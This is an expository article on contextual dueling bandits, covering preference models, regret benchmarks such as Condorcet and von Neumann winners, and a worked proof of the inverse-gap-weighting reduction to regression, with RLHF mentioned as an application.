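# Contextual Dueling Bandits by Reduction to Regression: Algorithms, Regret Bounds and Use in Online RLHF

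## Learning from comparisons, and the idea of a regression oracle

A contextual dueling bandit is a repeated decision problem in which a learner sees some information about the current situation, chooses two of the available actions, and finds out only which of the two did better. It is a variant of the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, which is the standard mathematical model of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. In the ordinary bandit, the learner picks one option and receives a numerical reward instead of a comparison. Saha and Schapire (2025), in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, call the problem central to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the use of people's preferences to train AI systems, but much of the earlier work was aimed at search engines and recommender systems.

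*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) uses web search as its running example. When a user types a query, the search engine has several candidate rankings of documents. It mixes two of them into a single results page and records the user's clicks. If the clicks favour documents from the first ranking, that ranking wins. The result gives no information about the rankings left out or about how good the winner is in absolute terms, so the winner may only be the better of two poor rankings.

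Dueling bandits learn from comparisons mainly because people are better at comparing than at scoring. To borrow an example from Saha and Schapire's conference slides, it is easier to say whether you like film A more than film B than to give a film a mark out of five. Saha and Gopalan (2020) give the same reason for studying the problem in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*. Collecting clicks on the mixed results pages also costs far less than paying experts to judge the relevance of each document.

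### One round of the problem

The context $x$ is what the learner sees before it chooses. Here it is the query, perhaps with some facts about the user. The actions are the $K$ available options, here the candidate rankings. A duel is one comparison of two chosen actions in a given context. A policy is a rule that maps each context to an action.

The standard protocol, as Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, set it out, runs for $T$ rounds. In round $t$:

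1. Nature (the customary name for whatever process generates the data) draws a context $x_t$ together with a preference matrix $P_t$, and reveals only the context.
2. The learner chooses two actions, $a_t$ and $b_t$, usually at random from a distribution $p_t$ that it has just computed.
3. The learner observes a verdict $o_t$, which is $+1$ if $a_t$ wins and $-1$ if $b_t$ wins. The probability of $+1$ is $(P_t[a_t,b_t]+1)/2$.

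The preference matrix is a $K$ by $K$ table with entries in $[-1,1]$. Entry $(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ beats $b$ minus the probability that $b$ beats $a$, which is also the average verdict if the two were to duel many times. Swapping the two actions flips the sign, and the diagonal is zero. Many papers use plain winning probabilities $Q$ instead, and the conversion is $P = 2Q-1$. Here are the entries for three of the five actions in an example from Saha and Schapire's slides:

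| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Action 2 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Action 5 | −0.20 | −0.22 | 0 |

So action 1 beats action 5 in 60% of duels (an entry of 0.20), and action 2 beats it in 61%.

In the contextual problem, the matrix can differ between rounds even when the context is the same, because two people may type the same query and want different things. The learner can at best learn the average matrix for each context $x$, usually written $f^\star(x)$.

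A preference matrix need not come from any underlying scale of merit. Often, though, it is natural to suppose that each action has a hidden reward $r(x,a)$ and that the duel compares the two rewards noisily. A link function then turns the difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. Saha and Gopalan use the logistic sigmoid:

$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } b \mid x)=\sigma\bigl(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

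This is the Bradley–Terry–Luce (BTL) model. Two actions with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning, and an action whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, which corresponds to a matrix entry of about 0.46.

The BTL model is restrictive, and the table above already violates it. Action 1 beats action 2 slightly more than half the time, so under the model it must have the higher reward. It should then beat action 5 at least as often as action 2 does, but it doesn't. The table is inconsistent with every other increasing link function too, because the argument uses only the order of the rewards. Preferences can also violate the model more severely by running in a circle, with $a$ beating $b$, $b$ beating $c$ and $c$ beating $a$. Dudík and colleagues point out that a population can have circular preferences even if each person in it is consistent.

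### Exploring with duels

Any bandit learner has to divide its effort. It can exploit, choosing what currently looks best, or explore, trying something less promising in order to find out more. Theorists score the outcome by regret, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds against some well-informed benchmark. (For duels the choice of benchmark takes some care.)

A crude scheme shows the trade-off. Krishnamurthy (2022), in *Lecture 4*, a set of course notes on single-action contextual bandits, describes a learner that acts at random for $N$ rounds, picks the policy that did best on that data, and follows it from then on. The exploration costs up to $N$. The chosen policy is still somewhat wrong, by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ in each round, and that error recurs in all the remaining rounds. With $K$ actions and a policy class $\Pi$, the total is of the order

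$$N+T\sqrt{\frac{K\log|\Pi|}{N}}.$$

The best choice of $N$ makes this grow as $T^{2/3}$. The optimal rate is $\sqrt{T}$, and reaching it requires a learner that explores less as it becomes more certain. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, ignoring other factors.

Duels complicate exploration. An ordinary bandit learner that always chooses the action it estimates to be best still observes that action's reward. A dueling learner that only exploits must compare that action with itself, so the outcome is a fair coin flip under any preference matrix and gives no information about preferences.

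The result of a comparison also lacks information that a reward would carry. Under the BTL model, adding the same amount to every reward in a context doesn't change any preference probability, so the learner can recover only the differences between rewards, not their level. Without such a model, the learner also has more to estimate, since ten actions have ten average rewards in each context but 45 separate pairwise preferences.

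Duels give the learner less information than rewards do, but this does not change how regret scales with $T$. According to Krishnamurthy, the smallest regret that any learner can guarantee with rewards, against the best policy in a finite class $\Pi$, grows as $\sqrt{KT\log|\Pi|}$. Saha and Krishnamurthy give the same expression for duels. The hard part is finding an algorithm that reaches this rate and also runs in reasonable time.

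### Reducing the problem to regression

Running time is a serious obstacle here. The classical way to reach the optimal rate keeps a weight for every policy and updates all of them each round, so its computation depends on the number of policies, while its regret depends only on the logarithm of that number. For example, there are $10^{100}$ policies that assign one of 10 actions to each of 100 contexts. The natural logarithm of $10^{100}$ is about 230, which is small enough for a regret bound, but no computer could store $10^{100}$ weights.

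A reduction avoids the list by using an existing method for the statistical work. *Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) does this for single-action contextual bandits with regression, which predicts a number from some inputs. For duels, when a context arrives, the learner uses the regression method to predict the verdict for every pair of actions and collects the predictions in a preference matrix $\hat Y$. A separate rule turns $\hat Y$ into a distribution $p$ over pairs. The learner draws a pair from $p$, observes the result of the duel, and passes it back to the regression method as a new training example.

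The rule uses only the regression method's predictions, so the method could be a linear model, a decision tree or a neural network. The proof uses only a stated bound on how wrong those predictions can be. A regression method used as a black box in this way is called an oracle. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it runs in polynomial time, not counting the calls to the oracle. Practitioners can use whatever regression software works best on their data, and a method with a smaller error bound gives the whole system a better guarantee without a new proof.

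Earlier work, including that of Dudík and colleagues, mostly assumed an oracle for cost-sensitive classification rather than regression. Such an oracle takes a dataset with the cost of every action in every context and returns the policy in the class with the lowest total cost. Foster and Rakhlin object that this problem is intractable even for simple classes, so real implementations use heuristics. Least-squares regression is easier to solve, since it has an exact formula for linear models and gradient methods work well for other models.

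The regression method works with a function class $F$. For duels, each $f$ in $F$ maps a context to a preference matrix, so $f(x)[a,b]$ is its prediction for one pair. Realizability is the assumption that $F$ contains the function $f^\star$ that gives the true average preference matrix in each context. $F$ doesn't have to model individual users. If half the users who type a query strongly prefer one ranking and the other half strongly prefer the other, $F$ only needs a function that predicts zero for that pair. Realizability is still a strong assumption. Krishnamurthy tells his students that it certainly won't hold in practice, but that algorithms designed under it work quite well anyway.

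#### Online oracles

An online regression oracle predicts each outcome before seeing it, and must do well on any sequence of data, including one that reacts to its own earlier predictions. That last part matters because the learner's choices determine which duels the oracle gets to see. If $\hat y_t$ is the oracle's prediction for the pair that actually duels in round $t$, the requirement is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t-o_t)^2-\inf_{f\in F}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(f(x_t)[a_t,b_t]-o_t\bigr)^2\;\le\;\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T).$$

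The left side is the oracle's regret, which is its total square loss minus that of the best function in $F$ chosen in hindsight. $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)$ denotes this regret or, in theorems, a known upper bound on it.

The subtraction is essential because verdicts are $+1$ or $-1$, so even perfect knowledge of the probabilities leaves a large loss. If the true entry is 0.2, predicting exactly 0.2 gives an average loss of $1-0.2^2=0.96$ per round, or about 9,600 over 10,000 rounds. The excess can be much smaller. For a finite class $F$, some oracles keep it to order $\log|F|$ regardless of the number of rounds, and for a class of a million functions that logarithm is about 14.

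Realizability is what turns a small excess into accurate predictions. Since the average verdict is $f^\star$, expanding the squares gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat y-o)^2-(f^\star-o)^2\bigr]=(\hat y-f^\star)^2,$$

and the noise drops out. Summed over rounds, the squared distance between prediction and truth is therefore at most about $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)$, up to constants and a small term for bad luck. Note that this covers only the pairs that duelled. The predictions for pairs the learner never tries could be badly wrong, which is why the sampling rule has to do some exploring of its own.

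#### Offline oracles

An offline regression oracle is closer to what most people mean by fitting a model. It takes a batch of independent examples and returns one function, typically the one with the smallest total square loss on the batch. Its guarantee bounds the function's expected error on new examples from the same distribution. For a finite, realizable class with rewards between 0 and 1, Krishnamurthy proves that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected squared error after $n$ examples is at most $12\log(2|F|/\delta)/n$. With a million functions, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is about 0.023.

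*Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) calls the offline oracle the milder assumption because it is simpler to implement and statistical learning theory provides many more guarantees for it. But an offline oracle's accuracy is guaranteed only on the distribution that produced its data. A bandit learner keeps changing how it samples, so a function that is accurate on past duels may be poor on the pairs the learner tries next. The known guarantees for offline oracles therefore require contexts drawn independently from one fixed distribution, whereas Foster and Rakhlin's online reduction works even if an adversary picks the contexts.

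### The open question of 2015

Dueling bandits date from 2009, and for some years most of the theory ignored context. Dudík and colleagues posed the contextual problem in 2015. One of their algorithms had optimal regret, but its running time was proportional to the number of policies. The others were fast, given a classification oracle, but had regret of order $T^{2/3}$. In Saha and Krishnamurthy's view, this left open whether a single algorithm for contextual dueling bandits could be both computationally efficient and statistically optimal.

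Their own answer, in a paper that dates from 2021 and came out in the 2022 proceedings of the Algorithmic Learning Theory conference, is yes, if realizability holds and an online regression oracle is available. Their algorithm, MinMaxDB, has regret of order

$$\sqrt{K\,T\cdot \mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)},$$

and the work it does on top of the oracle is polynomial in $K$. For a finite class this gives $\sqrt{KT\log|F|}$, the optimal rate.

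Strictly speaking, that result answers a related question, because the 2015 algorithms do not assume realizability and use a different oracle. Saha and Krishnamurthy warn that the two sets of results are not directly comparable, and they leave the case without realizability open. *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) has since come within logarithmic factors of the optimal regret without that assumption, but only for single-action bandits whose losses are fixed in advance, not for duels. The remaining question, a more exact form of the one from 2015, is how much an ordinary regression method and a good sampling rule can achieve when the only feedback is the outcome of a comparison, and which assumptions that requires.

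## Choosing the preference model and the measure of regret

Regret compares the learner with a benchmark, and for duels the right benchmark depends on which preferences are possible. With ordinary rewards, the benchmark is the action with the highest average reward. A preference matrix may not identify a best action. If preferences form a cycle in which every action loses to some other action, it is unclear what "best" should mean. Defining regret therefore requires choosing a preference model first.

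### Models of preference

The most permissive model assumes only realizability, so the average matrix $f^\star(x)$ can be any preference matrix, including one with cycles. Saha and Krishnamurthy work in this model, and so do Saha and Schapire. Their guarantees cover populations of users who disagree, but a best action may not exist.

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, add the assumption that preferences are transitive. If $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, each more often than not, then $a$ also beats $c$ more often than not. This rules out cycles, and they show that every context then has an action that no other action beats.

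Transitivity is still a weaker assumption than hidden rewards. In Saha and Schapire's example, the preferences among actions 1, 2 and 5 are transitive, but no set of rewards can produce them.

Most theory of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), including the recent *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026), assumes that every preference comes from hidden rewards through the BTL model. This assumption lets a learner predict duels it has never seen. If $a$ beats $b$ in 73% of duels and $b$ beats $c$ in 73%, each reward difference is about 1, so $a$'s reward is about 2 higher than $c$'s and $a$ should beat $c$ 88% of the time. Under general preferences, those two results imply nothing about $a$ against $c$, and $c$ might even win every time.

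### Regret against a fixed benchmark

Most of the older work on dueling bandits assumes a Condorcet winner, an action $a^\star$ that beats every other action. With a single preference matrix $P$ and no context, the usual regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P[a^\star,a_t]+P[a^\star,b_t]}{2}.$$

In Saha and Schapire's example, action 1 is the Condorcet winner. A duel between actions 2 and 5 has regret $(0.06+0.20)/2=0.13$, a duel between actions 1 and 5 has regret 0.10, and a duel between action 1 and itself has zero regret. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) defines regret the same way but uses winning probabilities minus one half, so its regrets are half as large.

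Both actions count toward the regret because the learner chose both, and in many applications the user receives both. A search page that mixes a good ranking with a bad one is worse than a page built from the good one alone. As Busa-Fekete and colleagues note, the regret is zero if the best action duels itself, but a learner with a clear favourite still incurs regret whenever it tests another action.

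In some applications, only the better of the two chosen actions matters. *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) gives the example of content recommendation, where a user loses nothing as long as their favourite item is on offer. Weak regret counts the smaller of the two actions' shortfalls, while strong regret counts the larger, so weak regret is zero in any round where either action is the Condorcet winner.

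Busa-Fekete and colleagues argue that switching between these versions doesn't change the problem fundamentally when the number of rounds is known, since most methods begin by identifying the best action anyway. That is true of those methods, but an algorithm designed for weak regret can do much better by keeping its current favourite in one slot and testing challengers in the other, which adds no weak regret once the favourite is the true winner. According to *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026), Chen and Frazier's algorithm has expected weak regret of order $K^2$ when a Condorcet winner exists, with no dependence on $T$, though the bound gets worse when the winning margins are small. The bounds for regression-based contextual dueling algorithms count the regret of both actions, so they don't show this improvement.

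The benchmark doesn't have to be a Condorcet winner, or even a single action. Saha and Krishnamurthy define fixed-benchmark regret for any fixed distribution $q^\star$ over actions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a^\star\sim q^\star}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{(a_t,b_t)\sim p_t}\,\frac{P[a^\star,a_t]+P[a^\star,b_t]}{2}\right].$$

This is useful because there is often no Condorcet winner. Dudík and colleagues tested the assumption that one exists on a Microsoft search dataset with 136 ranking functions. They drew random subsets of the functions and simulated the clicks of users looking for general information on a broad topic. The chance that a subset had a Condorcet winner dropped rapidly as the subset grew. A contextual learner may be choosing among an enormous number of policies, so a policy that beats all the others is even less likely to exist.

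Their own measure for the contextual problem, policy regret, therefore doesn't assume a winner. It compares the learner with whichever policy in the class $\Pi$ does best against the learner's choices over the whole run. If $\pi_t$ is short for $\pi(x_t)$, the action that policy $\pi$ picks in round $t$, the formula is

$$\text{Policy-Regret}_T=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{f^\star(x_t)[\pi_t,a_t]+f^\star(x_t)[\pi_t,b_t]}{2}.$$

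This is Saha and Krishnamurthy's restatement. The 2015 original uses each round's hidden matrix $P_t$ instead of the average matrix $f^\star(x_t)$. If this regret grows more slowly than $T$, no policy in $\Pi$ beats the learner by a noticeable margin in the long run.

### Rock, paper, scissors

The children's game is the simplest case with no best action, and Saha and Krishnamurthy use its matrix to show why a dueling learner has to randomise:

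| | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose the learner commits to a pair and an opponent who knows the matrix picks one action to play against both. Against rock and scissors, the opponent picks rock, which ties with one and beats the other, for an average margin of 1/2. Against rock and paper it picks paper, and against scissors and paper it picks scissors, also winning by 1/2 on average. If the learner plays the same action twice, it loses by 1. So a learner that doesn't randomise loses at least 1/2 per round to the strongest opponent, or at least 5,000 over 10,000 rounds.

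If the learner chooses each action with probability 1/3, any action the opponent picks is equally likely to win, lose or tie, so its average margin is zero.

The uniform distribution is an example of a von Neumann winner, the solution that Dudík and colleagues proposed for matrices without a Condorcet winner. It is a distribution $w$ over actions that no action beats on average:

$$\sum_{a}w(a)\,P[a,b]\ge 0\quad\text{for every action } b.$$

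Every preference matrix has one. To see why, treat the matrix as a game between two players who each choose a distribution, $w$ for the row player and $u$ for the column player, with $w^\top P u$ as the row player's average margin. Any distribution ties with itself, because $P$ changes sign when the players swap places. If the row player has to reveal $w$ first, the column player can copy it, so the row player can't secure more than 0. If the column player has to go first, the row player can copy, so it gets at least 0. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that the order makes no difference:

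$$\max_w\min_u w^\top P u=\min_u\max_w w^\top P u.$$

The left side is at most 0 and the right side is at least 0, so both are 0. So some $w$ achieves at least 0 against every opponent.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner puts all its weight on that action. Otherwise it could in theory spread its weight over many actions, but in practice it usually uses only a few. Dudík and colleagues sampled over a million preference matrices from the search dataset and found that the von Neumann winner never put weight on more than five actions, and usually on one or three. Nash-style training of language models has a similar target, which *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as a regularised von Neumann winner.

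### Borda and Copeland winners

Two older substitutes for a Condorcet winner come from voting theory. The Copeland winner is the action that beats the largest number of other actions. The Borda winner has the highest chance of beating an opponent drawn uniformly from the other actions, and its score is

$$b(i)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}Q[i,j],$$

where $Q[i,j]$ is the plain probability that $i$ beats $j$. Both always exist, apart from ties, and both name a single action, which is convenient for a designer who wants to deploy one thing.

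The main objection to the Copeland and Borda winners is that adding a duplicate of an action can change them. In rock, paper, scissors, all three actions tie under both rules. If we add a second copy of rock, paper beats two actions while the others each beat one, so paper becomes the sole Copeland winner. It also becomes the sole Borda winner, with a score of 2/3, compared with 1/2 for each rock and 1/3 for scissors, even though it still loses to scissors every time. The von Neumann winner splits rock's probability of 1/3 between the two copies and leaves the other probabilities unchanged.

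Dudík and colleagues give a longer example of the same effect and argue that it matters especially in the contextual problem, because a policy class may contain many policies that behave identically. They also construct a five-action matrix in which one action is both the Copeland and the Borda winner, yet the von Neumann winner gives it no weight. In their search data, though, the von Neumann winner gave weight to at least one Copeland winner in over 99.9% of the sampled matrices.

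Borda scores also have a statistical drawback. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, measure regret as the gap between the Borda winner's score and the average score of the two chosen actions. When the preference matrix can change arbitrarily from round to round, they prove that the best possible regret is of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. This rate is worse than $\sqrt{T}$ because two good actions may differ only in how often they beat bad ones. To tell them apart, the learner has to keep playing actions it has already identified as bad, which adds regret in each of those rounds.

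### Best-response regret

Saha and Krishnamurthy's measure, best-response regret, extends the argument from rock, paper, scissors to every context. In round $t$, the average margin by which an action $a$ would beat the learner's randomised choices is

$$\ell_t(a)=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(a_t,b_t)\sim p_t}\Bigl[f^\star(x_t)[a,a_t]+f^\star(x_t)[a,b_t]\Bigr].$$

Best-response regret adds up the margin of the strongest opponent in each round:

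$$\text{BR-Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{a}\,\ell_t(a).$$

The paper's definition also lets the opponent randomise, but this doesn't change the regret, because an average over actions can't exceed the value of the best action. Each term in the regret is at least zero, since the opponent could copy the learner's distribution. A term is zero when the learner draws both of its actions from a von Neumann winner of $f^\star(x_t)$.

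The definition takes the maximum outside the expectation, so the opponent knows $p_t$ but has to choose before the learner draws its pair. If the definition took the maximum after the draw, randomising would not help. In rock, paper, scissors, two independent uniform draws match a third of the time, giving a regret of 1, and differ two thirds of the time, giving a regret of 1/2. The ideal learner would then average a regret of 2/3 per round, and no learner could do better than 1/2, so regret would have to grow in proportion to $T$.

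This is a demanding measure, and a bound on it carries over to the others. For fixed-benchmark regret, the proof is one line. With a single preference matrix,

$$\text{FB-Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q^\star}[\ell_t(a)]\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a \ell_t(a)=\text{BR-Regret}_T,$$

because an average is never larger than a maximum. Regret against a Condorcet winner, averaged over the learner's randomness, is the special case in which $q^\star$ puts all its weight on that action.

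Policy regret takes one more step, since it counts the pairs that the learner actually drew. Fix a policy $\pi$. In round $t$, its margin over the drawn pair lies between −1 and 1, and the average of that margin over the draw is $\ell_t(\pi(x_t))$. Hoeffding's inequality, in the version for sequences where each step can depend on earlier ones, limits how far luck can push the total above the sum of these averages. With probability at least $1-\delta/|\Pi|$, the excess is at most $\sqrt{2T\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}$. Adding up the failure probabilities of all $|\Pi|$ policies shows that the bound holds for every policy at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. And $\ell_t(\pi(x_t))$ is at most $\max_a\ell_t(a)$, so

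$$\text{Policy-Regret}_T\;\le\;\text{BR-Regret}_T+\sqrt{2T\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}.$$

With 10,000 rounds, a million policies and $\delta=0.01$, the extra term is about 607, or 0.06 per round. It has no factor of $K$, so it is smaller than the optimal rate for policy regret, $\sqrt{KT\log|\Pi|}$, and adding it doesn't worsen that rate.

The inequalities don't hold in reverse. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner could cycle through rock against rock, scissors against scissors and paper against paper. Any fixed action wins one round in three, loses one and ties one, so the learner's regret against every fixed benchmark is zero after each cycle. Its best-response regret is 1 in every round, because an opponent who knows the learner's next action can always beat it.

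However, the stronger guarantee, on best-response regret, is available in fewer situations. The opponent in best-response regret can respond to each context in any way, while the opponent in policy regret must use one policy from $\Pi$ throughout. Saha and Krishnamurthy point out that no learner can achieve best-response regret sublinear in $T$ without realizability, although sublinear policy regret is always possible.

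### Reward regret

If preferences do come from hidden rewards, the natural measure is the reward that the learner gives up. Let $a_t^\star$ be the action with the highest reward in context $x_t$. Reward regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r(x_t,a_t^\star)-\frac{r(x_t,a_t)+r(x_t,b_t)}{2}\right).$$

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* uses this definition. Sekhari and colleagues leave out the factor of one half and write regret in terms of a preference function, which a link function turns into probabilities. When the preference function is a difference in rewards, their regret is twice the one above.

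When preferences depend on hidden rewards through an increasing link function, the strongest opponent is always $a_t^\star$, so the learner need not randomise once it knows the best action. Best-response regret and reward regret then have the same benchmark but different units. Under the BTL model, an action whose reward is 1 below the best loses to it by a margin of 0.46, and an action 10 below loses by just under 1. Converting a bound on best-response regret into one on reward regret therefore multiplies it by a factor that depends on how large the reward gaps can be.

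## The single-action method: inverse-gap weighting with rewards

When the learner observes rewards, it chooses only one action per round, and the proof of the reduction to regression is short enough to give in full. Foster and Rakhlin's algorithm for this setting is SquareCB. The pairwise algorithms keep its overall design but replace the rule for choosing actions.

Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, and $f^\star(x,a)$ is the average reward of action $a$ in context $x$. The benchmark for regret is the best action in each context. Realizability and $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)$ mean the same as before, except that the oracle predicts rewards instead of verdicts.

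### The algorithm

Foster and Rakhlin state SquareCB for losses. In Krishnamurthy's version, which uses rewards, each round has five steps:

1. The learner sees the context and asks the oracle for a predicted reward $\hat y(a)$ for each of the $K$ actions.
2. It finds $b$, the action with the highest prediction.
3. It gives every other action the probability
$$p(a)=\frac{1}{K+\gamma\,\bigl(\hat y(b)-\hat y(a)\bigr)}.$$
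4. It gives $b$ all the remaining probability.
5. It draws an action from $p$, observes the reward, and passes the context, action and reward to the oracle as a new training example.

The rule is called inverse-gap weighting because $\hat y(b)-\hat y(a)$ is the predicted gap of action $a$. The $K$ in the denominator keeps each probability in step 3 at or below $1/K$, so at least $1/K$ remains for $b$. The extra computation is small, since each round takes $K$ predictions, one oracle update and some arithmetic.

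Suppose there are three actions with predicted rewards 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and $\gamma=20$. Action 2 has a gap of 0.4 and gets probability $1/(3+8)\approx0.09$. Action 3 has a gap of 0.5 and gets $1/(3+10)\approx0.08$. Action 1 gets the remaining 0.83. This table shows how the probabilities move with $\gamma$. The last column gives the expected regret if the predictions were exactly right:

| $\gamma$ | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Predicted regret |
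|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.618 | 0.200 | 0.182 | 0.171 |
| 20 | 0.832 | 0.091 | 0.077 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 0.958 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.9955 | 0.0025 | 0.0020 | 0.002 |

With $\gamma=0$ the learner ignores the predictions, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches pure exploitation. For large $\gamma$, the learner picks an inferior action with probability roughly $1/(\gamma\cdot\text{gap})$, so it tests worse actions less often. Each inferior action's contribution to the predicted regret is its gap times its probability, which is about $1/\gamma$ regardless of the gap. In the last row, actions 2 and 3 each contribute about 0.001.

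Krishnamurthy gives a second way to read the formula. If the oracle wrongly predicts that an action is very bad, a single trial of that action reveals a large error, so the learner doesn't need to try it often.

The formula is much older than SquareCB. Naoki Abe and Philip Long proposed it in 1999 for problems with linear rewards. According to Foster and Rakhlin, their paper also contains essentially the first formulation of the contextual bandit problem. Later work on linear bandits took other approaches, and the technique fell out of use. Foster and Rakhlin recognized that the same formula works for any function class if the predictions come from an online regression oracle.

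### The inequality for one round

As with duels, the oracle's guarantee covers only the actions the learner plays. Suppose that action 3 in the example has an average reward of 1.0 instead of the predicted 0.4, and that the other two predictions are correct. A learner that always plays action 1 loses 0.1 in every round. The error never shows up in its data, because it observes rewards only for action 1, whose average reward it predicts correctly.

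SquareCB avoids this trap because its probabilities satisfy an inequality that ties regret to prediction error. Let $a^\star$ be the action with the highest true reward, and drop the context from the notation. Then

$$\sum_a p(a)\bigl[f^\star(a^\star)-f^\star(a)\bigr]\;\le\;\frac{2K}{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{4}\sum_a p(a)\bigl(\hat y(a)-f^\star(a)\bigr)^2 .$$

The left side is the expected regret in this round. On the right, the first term is a fixed allowance for exploration, and the second is proportional to the expected squared error on the action the learner plays.

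In the example with $\gamma=20$, the learner's expected regret is about 0.13. It plays action 3 with probability 0.077, and the squared error for that action is $0.6^2=0.36$, so the expected squared error is 0.028. Multiplying this by $\gamma/4=5$ gives 0.14, which exceeds the regret even without the exploration term. If the oracle's total expected squared error is at most 14, it can repeat an error of this size for only about 500 rounds.

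#### Proof

The proof splits the regret into three parts and bounds each one. Write $u(a)=\hat y(b)-\hat y(a)$ for the predicted gap. Playing $a^\star$ costs nothing, so only the other actions matter. For each of them,

$$f^\star(a^\star)-f^\star(a)=\underbrace{f^\star(a^\star)-\hat y(a^\star)}_{\text{best action underrated}}+\underbrace{u(a)-u(a^\star)}_{\text{predicted difference}}+\underbrace{\hat y(a)-f^\star(a)}_{\text{played action overrated}} .$$

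The only tool is the fact that $z\le cz^2+\frac{1}{4c}$ for any number $z$ and any $c>0$, which follows from expanding a square.

**Played action overrated.** Taking $c=\gamma/4$ gives

$$\hat y(a)-f^\star(a)\le\frac{\gamma}{4}\bigl(\hat y(a)-f^\star(a)\bigr)^2+\frac1\gamma .$$

Averaged over the actions other than $a^\star$, this contributes their share of the squared error plus at most $1/\gamma$.

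The predicted difference, weighted by $p$ and summed over the actions other than $a^\star$, equals $\sum_a p(a)u(a)-u(a^\star)$. Action $b$ has zero gap. For each of the other $K-1$ actions, $p(a)u(a)=u(a)/(K+\gamma u(a))$, which is less than $1/\gamma$, so the total is at most $(K-1)/\gamma-u(a^\star)$.

**Best action underrated.** The learner may rarely play $a^\star$, so this is the dangerous part. If the oracle does not underrate $a^\star$, the contribution is zero or negative. Otherwise, taking $c=\gamma p(a^\star)/4$ bounds it by

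$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,p(a^\star)\bigl(f^\star(a^\star)-\hat y(a^\star)\bigr)^2+\frac{1}{\gamma\,p(a^\star)} .$$

The last term could be huge if $p(a^\star)$ is small, but the predicted difference left a $-u(a^\star)$ to set against it. If $a^\star\ne b$, the formula for $p$ gives

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,p(a^\star)}-u(a^\star)=\frac{K+\gamma u(a^\star)}{\gamma}-u(a^\star)=\frac K\gamma .$$

If $a^\star=b$, the gap is zero and $p(a^\star)\ge1/K$, so the difference is again at most $K/\gamma$.

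Adding the three parts gives the squared-error term plus $1/\gamma+(K-1)/\gamma+K/\gamma=2K/\gamma$, as claimed.

The cancellation explains why the formula uses the inverse of the predicted gap. SquareCB gives an action a small probability only when its predicted gap is large. If that action is actually the best, the oracle's prediction must be off by at least half the gap, either for that action or for the one it ranked first. The allowance for rare sampling grows no faster than the predicted gap.

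### Adding up the rounds

The proof doesn't use the function class, earlier rounds, or any relation between the predictions and the truth. Foster and Rakhlin note that it would hold even if an adversary chose the true rewards afresh in every round. The learner therefore doesn't need confidence intervals or any other measure of the predictions' uncertainty. The function class and realizability matter only for the oracle's guarantee, which bounds the total squared error.

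Summing the inequality over $T$ rounds gives

$$\text{expected regret}\;\le\;\frac{2KT}{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{4}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a p_t(a)\bigl(\hat y_t(a)-f^\star(x_t,a)\bigr)^2 ,$$

where the expectation in each round is over the learner's draw. The oracle's guarantee concerns the actions that the learner actually drew and the rewards it actually saw, so one more step has to connect the two. Foster and Rakhlin show that, with high probability, the double sum is at most $2\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)+16\log(2/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure.

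The second term does not grow with $T$. A standard concentration bound would add a term of order $\sqrt T$, and because the sum is multiplied by $\gamma$, regret would then be of order $T^{3/4}$ even with the best choice of $\gamma$. Square loss avoids this because, in each round, the oracle's excess loss over $f^\star$ has a mean equal to the expected squared error and a variance at most four times that mean. So the noise in the excess loss shrinks as the predictions improve.

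Leaving out the terms in $\delta$, the bound on regret is

$$\frac{2KT}{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T).$$

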